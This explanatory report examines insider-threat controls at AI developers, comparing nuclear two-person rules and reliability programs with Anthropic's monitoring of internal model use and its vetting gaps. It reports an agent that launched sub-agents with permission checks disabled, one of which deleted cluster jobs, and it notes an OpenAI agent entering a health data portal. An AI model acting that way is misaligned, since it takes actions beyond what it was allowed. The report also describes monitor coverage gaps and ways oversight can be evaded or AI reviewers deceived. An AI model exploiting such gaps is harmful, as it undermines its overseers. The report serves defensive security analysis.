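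Anthropic controls staff access to unreleased models mostly by monitoring it. In February 2026, an AI supervisor checked at least a tenth of the code edits made and commands run by Claude's coding tool for more than 90 percent of employees. A small minority had opted out, for example because they worked with private customer data. The supervisor raised about 10,000 alarms a week. Software removed common false alarms and summarized the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

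In tests, this supervisor caught 91 percent of 187 simulated subtle attacks. Anthropic built it to catch misbehaving AI models, so the simulated attackers were models. A separate security system looks for malicious employees, but Anthropic published no test results for it with these results.

By August there were two monitors, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the share of internal use that each one covered.

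| Internal use | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning in common agent software | The model's output | All |
| Other extended reasoning with signs of tool use | The model's output | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Instructions and output | 25% |
| Other use with signs of tool use | Instructions and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Instructions and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

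The monitor with the fullest coverage reads only the output, not the employee's request. The other monitor reads the request, but for many uses it checks only a small share. If it picks requests at random, an employee who makes 100 requests in the category where it checks 0.2 percent has about an 18 percent chance of having at least one checked. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had extended monitoring to most other use of its frontier models as agents, but it gave no new percentages.

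Staff who know the monitoring system may also be able to avoid it. Anthropic acknowledged simple ways to disable the monitoring and described them only in the unredacted report. An employee of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed by August.

An Anthropic employee accidentally caused the deletion of a large number of jobs on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The employee, whose AI use was not logged, had given an agent an open-ended task there. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted the jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. It has since added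 controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass of permission checks, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It would be harder to stop an employee who wanted to remove the safeguards, and some staff and outside testers need models without them to measure what the models can do.

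Under its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind plans to review the case for a model's safety before large-scale internal use, as well as before release, if the model reaches certain thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for models that reach its highest capability rating, "Critical". That rule could soon matter. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

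OpenAI also divides its staff by project. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that only employees admitted to a project's "tent" could discuss that project in shared office space, and that some rooms required a fingerprint. This limits how many people know about an unreleased model, but not what those people can do with it.

### Contractors without safeguards

The largest gap that Anthropic has disclosed involved contractors rather than employees. Developers pay contractors to talk to models and rate their answers for training. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on any of Anthropic's platforms for this work. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges.

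A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged, so nobody reviewing those records could have seen that anything was missing. As at Minot, a single fault removed several protections at once.

Anthropic later had a Claude model search what the contractors and its own staff had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
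|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate tests of the safeguards | 378 |
| Others | 62 |

Staff read the 62 others and 30 of the deliberate tests and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring about what happened, provided the model flagged the right transcripts, but less so about the controls. The Next Web reports that Anthropic concluded similar undiscovered problems were now more likely to exist.

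In a second case, a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut it off within 90 minutes. The contractors did not obtain any weights, so a rule that protects only the weights would not have applied.

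### Changing a model's training or monitoring

An insider could also alter a model without taking anything, for example by adding training data that teaches it to behave badly in rare situations. Code review is the main control against this. In February 2026, changes to Anthropic's shared code were reviewed by a person before they were added. The shared code included most of the significant code for developing models but only some research code. Some changes needed extra reviews, and designated teams were responsible for the most sensitive parts of the code.

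An AI model also checked whether each change did what its description claimed, but this check may not be independent. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's main products and systems. If one Claude model writes a change and another reviews it, both may miss the same error, as Minot's crews did. Human review helps most if the reviewer does not simply accept the AI's findings.

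Models learn partly by attempting tasks in training environments, and a faulty environment can reward cheating. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. A saboteur's change could have passed review in the same way, though nobody was attempting sabotage in this case.

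By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behavior by insiders, whether people or AI systems. It has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights, which could reveal that someone had substituted an altered model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that, once AI can automate research, the industry prevent even insiders with the most access from using it to cause a catastrophe. Under the policy, this would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", whereas the nuclear system has no such control on the president. Anthropic's plan for itself relies on records and analysis, and does not include controls on its chief executive.

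### Checking the people

AI developers say much less about how they vet staff than about how their software restricts access. None of the ten controls Anthropic lists is a background check or a continuing evaluation of employees.

In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for several clearance levels and an insider-threat program that would encourage staff to report risks. At least some of this seems to exist, because the company's current policy refers to "regular-clearance" staff. In the policy, Anthropic promises these staff risk reports with few redactions, and promises at least 200 employees the unredacted version. The policy does not explain how someone gets or loses a clearance.

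Staff can also report anonymously if they think Anthropic is violating its commitments under the policy, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. The PRP's duty to report instead covers a colleague's drinking, debts or state of mind.

Anthropic left the vetting of its feedback contractors to the companies that supplied them. It has acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone seeking a biological weapon could probably have got a job with one of those companies.

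### Duties under the law and the EU code

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". It must also cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, and developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks. The law lets each developer choose its own controls against insiders, so a company could comply without background checks or a second approver, as long as it followed its published framework.

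The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about people. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, and must include insiders among them. The chapter's security measures include:

- background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access;
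- authorization only for people who need access to the weights, with a review at least every six months;
- protection against sabotage or theft by the models themselves.

Signing is voluntary, and a signatory may use other measures that achieve the same goals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused. The required check resembles the PRP's initial screening. The six-month review covers whether someone still needs access, but not whether that person is still reliable.

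### Thefts that reached the courts

In the industry's best-documented insider case, a Google engineer took confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its data centers, but no model weights. The engineer, Linwei Ding, copied the files between May 2022 and April 2023 while secretly working with technology companies in China. According to the indictment, he pasted the contents into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

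The indictment also alleges that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China, so that he seemed to be at work. The colleague may have seen this as a small favor, but it defeated a check on where Ding was. A data transfer limit designed for model weights would not have stopped him either, because documents are far smaller than weights. The designs he took could help a competitor train its own models but would not give it a finished one.

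In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files to a personal system before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. Such an order can limit the use of stolen files, but it comes after the copying and works only if the court can enforce it against the person who took them.

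### Two restrictions from late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The rule limits what staff may do with the model, however trustworthy they are. The delay gives the company time to find faults before the model is used to help build its successor, although faults that take longer than two weeks to appear would be missed.

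The other measure restricts knowledge. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies restricted access to the findings and withheld the methods. The nuclear weapons program similarly restricts access to its Sigma 14 secrets, which concern unauthorized detonation.

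Restricting access to the findings protects them only while nobody else can reproduce them. An employee barred from reading them might be able to ask the same model to find the weaknesses again. The companies said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Those safeguards would have to cover internal use, since staff can use unreleased models before any customer can.

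## Adapting the nuclear controls to unreleased AI systems

Approval rules for access to model weights do only part of what the two-person rule and personnel reliability programs do, so a developer that wanted both controls would have to design much of the system itself.

The closest published design comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group named after the highest of RAND's five security levels. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft that acknowledges contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes matching background checks to each employee's access. The table separates points found in the nuclear rules and these two proposals from inferences.

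| Step | Nuclear rule | Published AI proposal | Added by inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the dangerous actions | Access means a chance to tamper undetected | Each developer names the actions that need two people | The list itself |
| Sort the jobs | Critical and controlled positions | Five sensitivity levels, reviewed yearly | Sorting by what an account can do |
| Screen the people | PRP screening and continuing evaluation | Checks that deepen with access | Substitutes for medical records and polygraphs |
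| Require a second approver | Both team members can detect a wrong act | Two approvals for critical operations | A test of the approver's competence |
| Keep logs | Numbered seals | Logs of what staff ask and what models answer | Making the logs tamper-evident |
| Define emergencies | Narrow exceptions for immediate threats | A general caution about public safety | Letting one person stop a model but not release it |
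| Inspect the work | Surety inspections | The developer certifies its own secure facilities | Unannounced visits and planted requests |

An invented developer, Larkfield, with 4,000 staff, shows how the steps might work in practice.

### Listing the dangerous actions

A nuclear unit starts with the weapon and asks who can get close enough to tamper with it. Larkfield's staff can reach a model from almost any desk, so it makes more sense to start with what they could do. Thiergart and colleagues leave the choice to each developer but emphasize operations on its most capable models and on the cryptographic keys that protect them. Larkfield might decide that nobody may do any of the following alone:

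- copy weights out of protected storage or decrypt them;
- turn off a model's safeguards or the monitoring of its use;
- change the data or scoring code for a model in training;
- let an AI agent act on sensitive systems without permission checks;
- give another person or program the power to do any of these things.

Without the last item, an administrator could create a second account and approve his own requests.

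Ordinary use of the model cannot go on the list. If each of the 4,000 staff sent a model 50 requests a day and a colleague spent ten minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take about 33,000 hours a day, more than the 32,000 hours the whole staff works. A nuclear unit can forbid anyone to be alone with a warhead because few people need to touch one, but thousands of people at a developer may use an unreleased model every day.

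Weights also differ from warheads, and resemble launch codes, in that someone can copy them unseen. Copying leaves the original weights in place, so nothing is missing from storage as it would be after the theft of a warhead. The Air Force recovered all six warheads from the Minot flight, but nobody could be sure of having destroyed every copy of stolen weights.

Requiring a second person to approve copying cannot stop an employee from telling someone a secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that research methods matter as much as model weights, and that an employee could reveal many of them in a short conversation. He thought that only dozens of people at a developer need the details of any one breakthrough, so telling fewer people is the better protection.

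### Sorting the jobs

Larkfield puts 40 people in critical positions, because their accounts can start or approve an action on the list. Another 300 hold controlled positions, because they test models with reduced safeguards or maintain systems close to the weights, but they cannot carry out a listed action. The remaining 3,660 use unreleased models only with safeguards and monitoring on.

Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights, and a yearly review of every post. Just Security suggests three broad tiers, with a closer review of foreign contacts for anyone who queries an unreleased model. That would cover nearly everyone at a company like Larkfield, which is a reason to reserve the closer review for people who use models without the usual safeguards.

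The PRP separates critical from controlled positions mainly by technical knowledge, which works because few people know how to sabotage a warhead unnoticed. AI weakens this distinction because an employee who lacks the knowledge can ask a model for it. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he also used an employee AI tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026).

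Former OpenAI staff told the same reporters that anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many unrelated projects, because most of the code sat in a single repository. Its complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps the weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere. Larkfield should therefore sort jobs by what each account can reach, and assume that the account's owner can find out how to misuse that access.

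### Screening within the law

The nuclear program relies on government clearances, which Larkfield cannot get for its staff simply by asking. According to RAND, a person needs a government sponsor and official duties that require classified information to get a clearance. Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire, the SF-86, for all staff. For people with the most sensitive access, they would add interviews with the employee and references, and repeat the screening every 13 months. They acknowledge that private vetting has inherent limits and that developers may need the government's help to detect foreign agents.

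Identity checks should come first because they intrude little and address a known threat. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had been targeted by people seeking jobs under false identities. The company has also hired people from US intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff.

American employment law rules out or restricts several parts of the PRP for a private company.

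| PRP practice | Limit on a private employer | What Larkfield could do |
|---|---|---|
| Review of all health records | The Americans with Disabilities Act bars medical questions before a job offer and restricts them during employment | Ask a doctor for an opinion on fitness when an employee's conduct gives real cause |
| Random polygraphs for some posts | The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars them for most private employers | Interview the employee and check facts |
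| Background investigation | California requires disclosure, written consent and a right to request the report when an outside firm investigates | Tell candidates what the firm will examine |
| Questions about foreign ties | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by national origin | Ask everyone in the same post the same questions |

California's disclosure rule complicates counterintelligence screening. A witness quoted by Just Security told the Senate that a company should not have to show candidates an assessment of whether they might be spies. The article suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the developer only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for a few defined jobs. Either change would make screening easier, but candidates who never see the evidence cannot correct a mistaken identity or explain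 an innocent contact.

The files themselves create a risk. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk published on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the SF-86 asks about debts, relationships and foreign contacts, much of what a blackmailer would want to know. Aschenbrenner lists the theft of 22 million government clearance files among foreign spies' past successes. Larkfield should collect detailed answers only from its 340 certified people, store them apart from other personnel records and delete what it no longer needs.

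Screening has to continue after hiring. The *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021), a British government guide for private firms from the Industry Security Assurance Centre, covers monitoring and security culture as well as checks before hiring. If Larkfield removed people at the PRP's average rate of 4 percent a year, about 14 of the 340 would lose certification annually. Larkfield would need comparable jobs for them, because engineers who expect to lose their careers will not report problems such as a gambling debt. It should expect screening to find people under strain far more often than people with bad intentions, because saboteurs are rare.

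### Requiring a competent second approver

Civilian organizations already use two-person control for purely digital secrets, such as the key that secures the internet's system of names. Public Technical Identifiers' *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) warns that neglecting personnel security would jeopardize this control. The Air Force pairs only certified people for much the same reason.

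Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve operations on weights, at least one of them from the most heavily screened group. A developer can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between the two people so that neither knows all of it. But both people could approve a request without understanding it.

Suppose Haas, an engineer at Larkfield, wants to copy a model's weights to another computing cluster for a speed test. The approver, Orton, runs similar tests and had to find the faults in a set of sample requests to qualify for the role. She reads the test plan before she opens the request and works out that Haas needs one copy on one cluster for six hours. Haas has requested copies on two clusters for 30 days, so Orton sends the request back. A manager who knew only that Haas was trustworthy would probably have approved it.

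Unlike a partner in a no-lone zone, Orton does not see what Haas does next. Thiergart and colleagues would narrow that gap by allowing only tested and cryptographically signed code to run on systems with direct access to the weights, so that the program that runs is the one somebody examined. When Haas has to work by hand, Larkfield could require both engineers to stay in the session, which would close if either left.

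Larkfield has 60 sensitive actions a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes ten staff hours, or an average of 15 minutes a day for each of the 40 people in critical positions. The work will not divide evenly. If only six people understand half of the requests, each of them spends 50 minutes a day reviewing those.

Requesters spend more time waiting than approvers spend reviewing. If an approver takes 20 minutes on average to begin a 10-minute review, each requester waits half an hour, which adds up to 30 hours a day across the 60 requests. Haas can do something else in the meantime, but a stalled experiment may leave expensive computers idle. Larkfield needs enough approvers on duty at night and in other time zones that people don't look for ways around the rule.

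AI agents make the two-person rule harder to apply. An agent working for Haas may act under his credentials, so if he approves its request, he has in effect approved his own work. Larkfield should give every agent a separate identity, record who started it, and bar that person from approving its requests. Agents could also raise the number of sensitive actions from 60 to 600 a day. Reviews would then take 100 hours a day, or two and a half hours for each person in a critical position, and few people would keep reading carefully.

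### When approval becomes a click

Almost every request at Larkfield is legitimate, so an approver who stops reading them will probably see no bad result for years. Reviews might start to get less careful before a product release, when requests arrive in bursts and a manager thanks whoever clears them fastest. Engineers might then send their requests to a friend who always answers quickly. Later, someone might add an AI summary to the approval page, and approvers might read the summary instead of the command. These invented figures show what the records might look like over a year.

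| Measure | First month | Twelfth month |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time spent on a request | 9 minutes | 25 seconds |
| Requests refused or sent back | 6% | 0.2% |
| Requests that go to the engineer's usual approver | 15% | 70% |
| Planted faulty requests caught | 18 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

Every request in the twelfth month still has two names on it, so a check that only counted approvals would find nothing wrong. The first three measures could have innocent explanations, such as approvers getting faster with practice or engineers learning to write better requests. The planted requests are much stronger evidence because Larkfield knows that each one contained a fault.

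At 60 requests a day, 20 planted requests a month would be 1 to 2 percent of the total. The software must refuse to carry out a planted request even if somebody approves it. Approvers should know that planted requests exist but not when to expect them. Each approver would see about six a year, too few to rank individuals fairly. Larkfield should use the results to fix the workload or the approval page before it blames anyone, since people who fear punishment will try to spot the tests instead of reading the requests.

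### Could an AI be the second person?

An AI reviewer could read every request that 4,000 people and their agents send to a model, which no human team could do. It could also easily meet some of the Air Force's requirements for a team member. Larkfield could assign it to a task, give it the security rules and measure how often it detects a wrong act, as Anthropic did with its AI supervisor.

Certification is harder to adapt because the PRP draws on years of a person's conduct, and no comparable method establishes that a model is reliable. A model that passes every test might behave differently when the stakes are real. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as a form of insider threat, although their draft does not yet include measures specific to them. AI agents already pose a threat. In 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal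 of Australia's public health system, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

Independence is also a problem, as it is when one Claude model reviews another's code. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that attackers can write code or data to deceive an AI code reviewer. A conspirator who recruits Orton gains only her approval, but anyone who can change the AI reviewer's instructions controls every approval it gives.

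An AI reviewer does have advantages over Orton, since it doesn't get tired and nobody can coerce it by kidnapping its family. Larkfield should use one to watch everyday use, which would otherwise go unreviewed, and as an additional check on the 60 sensitive actions. It should not count the AI as one of the two people, and it should require two people to change the AI's instructions.

### Keeping logs that reveal tampering

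Larkfield's equivalent of the Air Force's seals would be a log of who requested each sensitive action, who approved it and what the computer then did. Just Security recommends also logging employees' prompts and the models' responses. In most industries a record of opened files is enough, but a model can produce secret technical information that was never in a file.

An ordinary log is weak protection against the administrator who maintains it. Alterations become visible if each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes entry 500, its code no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. An administrator could still recalculate every later code, so Larkfield should send the latest code every few minutes to an outside auditor, whose copy the administrator cannot change.

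Missing log entries need their own alarm, because one fault can switch off both a safeguard and its log, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Larkfield could number its entries and send a test message through each monitor every hour, so that a missing entry or test message sets off the alarm.

Logs, like seals, only show what happened afterwards. Larkfield cannot recall a model once it has been copied, so the log can support the second approver but not replace one.

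### Allowing for emergencies

The Air Force lets people break the two-person rule when there is an immediate threat to safety or security. Thiergart and colleagues adopt a general control under which organizations should consider the danger of requiring two people when public safety depends on a fast response. Neither source defines an emergency at an AI developer. Plausible examples include a theft in progress and an AI agent damaging outside systems.

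In both cases the urgent need is to stop something, so Larkfield could let any one of its 340 certified people cut a network connection, suspend an account or halt a model, but require two people to restore any of them. Nobody should be able to export weights or remove safeguards alone, even in an emergency, because a saboteur could create an emergency to get the chance. Stopping a model can also do harm if hospitals or other customers depend on it, so whoever stops it should have to alert a duty team at once and explain the decision the next day.

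A product launch or a competitor's announcement would not qualify for an exception. The Air Force does not make one for war exercises, and a company can likewise plan for a commercial deadline.

### Inspecting real work

Minot usually did well in inspections it had time to prepare for. Larkfield's inspectors should therefore arrive unannounced and observe ordinary work. On each visit they could pick five of the previous day's 60 actions at random and trace each from the request to the computer's own record. They could also sit beside an approver for an hour and ask several other approvers what "review" requires them to do. Different answers would be an early warning, since crews at Minot disagreed about what it meant to "verify" a payload.

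People take more care when someone is watching. The inspectors can estimate this effect by comparing review times during the visit with those in the weeks before it. Visits should be short, because the heavy inspections after 2007 led nuclear units to put preparing for inspectors ahead of their work.

The inspectors also need some independence from the managers they inspect. Thiergart and colleagues would let a developer's own security chief certify its secure facilities, but they list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance.

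### Who checks the executives?

Under the PRP, the official who certifies others must also be certified, so Larkfield's head of security should pass the same screening as the 40 people in critical positions. The chief executive poses a different problem because he could order two certified engineers to copy a model or switch off its monitoring. The engineers depend on him for their jobs, so their approvals would not be independent.

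*Control Plane*, a newsletter, reproduces part of a 2024 podcast in which the host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that Microsoft's chief executive could already get engineers to find flaws in Windows and use them to break into the president's computer. His guest, Leopold Aschenbrenner, answered, "They'd be shut down." That answer assumes someone outside the company finds out in time and is willing to act.

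Larkfield could make this more likely in three ways. The chief executive would have no account able to perform a listed action. For the most serious actions, such as turning off monitoring across the company, one of the two approvers would report to the board of directors, and only the board could dismiss that person. The outside auditor would receive the log directly. A board loyal to the chief executive could still defeat this arrangement, which is an argument for giving a regulator access to the log too.

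The main argument for the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch is that incoming missiles may leave only minutes to decide. That argument does not apply to an AI company, because no chief executive needs to export a model's weights that quickly.

### The case for government-style vetting

Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for treating AI developers like weapons programs. He called for security clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring, and approval by several people before any code could run. He thought developers protected secrets of the highest military value about as well as an ordinary startup would. One security expert he consulted estimated that even after a private crash program to improve security, China could probably steal the weights of a very advanced model if theft were its top priority.

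Later proposals share much of this view. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on more than 100 interviews to study how the United States could secure a national effort to build superintelligence. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, includes personnel security in a proposed national program. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report that researchers called for tighter limits on employee access after the arrest at OpenAI. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the security of leading developers is a national responsibility and should not be a private business decision.

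The strongest argument for government involvement is that intelligence agencies have information that companies cannot get. Larkfield might verify a candidate's degree and references without learning that a foreign intelligence service had recruited her. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, directs agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include "assisting with personnel vetting".

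Opponents of regulation reply that developers already have good reasons to protect themselves, because they do not want to lose to China or cause a catastrophe (War on the Rocks, 2025). But a company that pays for security bears the whole cost and may fall behind a careless rival, while others suffer much of the harm from a theft. OpenAI staff who warned their leaders about security over several years told reporters that management seemed to care more about keeping up with competitors.

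Another objection is that the language of national security helps to create the danger. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's account encourages the military rivalry he claims only to describe. This is a serious objection to a secret national project, which rivals could see as preparation for war. It is a weaker objection to requiring a second person to approve 60 actions a day, because that rule would also guard against criminals, disturbed employees and the company's own executives.

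### Research speed

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. Clearances could be especially slow. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that existing hiring and clearance procedures were too slow to bring outside AI specialists into government in a crisis. If every Larkfield researcher needed a clearance, new staff might wait months to start useful work.

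Aschenbrenner argues that the country is better off if its developers work at 90 percent speed and keep their lead than if they work at full speed and have everything stolen. He adds that tightening security gradually will disrupt research less than a sudden crackdown later.

His comparison depends on how likely theft is. Suppose a theft would wipe out a developer's lead and the controls would use up a tenth of that lead. If the chance of theft is 60 percent without controls, the controls are worth having as long as they reduce it below about 56 percent. If the chance is only 10 percent, they would have to eliminate it just to break even. Nobody knows the true figure, so it matters a great deal how much of the lead the controls would use up.

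Larkfield's ten hours of review take up about 0.03 percent of its staff's working day, and even counting time spent waiting, the share is far below a tenth. The objection about speed is therefore much stronger against requiring clearances for thousands of people or approval for every piece of code than against requiring approval for a short list of actions, where it is weak.

### Foreign-born staff

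About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to research that Just Security cites. At that rate, about 28 of the people in Larkfield's 40 critical positions would be foreign-born or foreign-educated, though many might be American citizens. Rules that exclude them could send some of the best researchers to competitors abroad, including in China.

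Such an exclusion can be abrupt. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June.

Just Security argues for judging contacts and conduct instead of nationality. Arms trade rules already do this for some transfers, based on regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business ties. This approach is fairer, but it will still burden immigrants most. A researcher who phones her parents in Shanghai every week has continuing foreign contact through no fault of her own, and a foreign government could threaten her parents to put pressure on her. Larkfield should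 give her a safe way to report such pressure, and require a second approver to limit what anyone could gain by threatening her.

Some cases have no good solution. Under the arms-trade rules, the government's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. Just Security would exclude them from work designed to draw weapons information out of a model, but not from all work with models.

### Whistleblowing

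A reliability program gives managers a way to remove a critic. A commander may refuse to certify people because he has lost confidence in them, without finding that they committed an offense. The Air Force took Major Hering off his launch course after he asked an awkward question. Aschenbrenner lists the power to threaten leakers with prison as an advantage of government security. The former OpenAI staff who described the company's weaknesses to reporters might have kept quiet under such a threat, and the public would have learned less about a real problem.

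Defenders can reply that employees can report dangers and still protect secrets. For example, an employee can warn a regulator about ineffective monitoring without revealing how to build the model. Larkfield could let staff take such concerns outside the company, and require an independent reviewer to approve the suspension of anyone who raises one. It should also require two people to open an individual's logs, so that a manager acting alone cannot search them for the source of a complaint.

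Internal channels are not enough by themselves. The OpenAI staff had already taken their concerns to the company's leaders and its board.

### Concentrated power

Government vetting could also give the government power over companies and their employees. The memorandum that offers help with vetting also seeks to prevent companies from disabling or restricting AI systems that the military depends on. It tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes this as a requirement to drop companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. An administration that wanted to prevent such limits could withhold approval from engineers who might refuse an improper order, removing people who would have acted as a check.

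The memorandum offers vetting help only to willing companies. Leaving vetting to companies would not remove the danger, since a chief executive could purge dissenters just as easily. It would be better to divide the decision. In the PRP, a clinic reports medical facts and makes a recommendation, and the commander decides. Agencies could likewise report what they know about a candidate and let Larkfield decide, with an appeal to someone independent of both. This would protect Larkfield's staff only as long as the company could reject the government's advice, which would be difficult if it relied on government contracts or export licenses.
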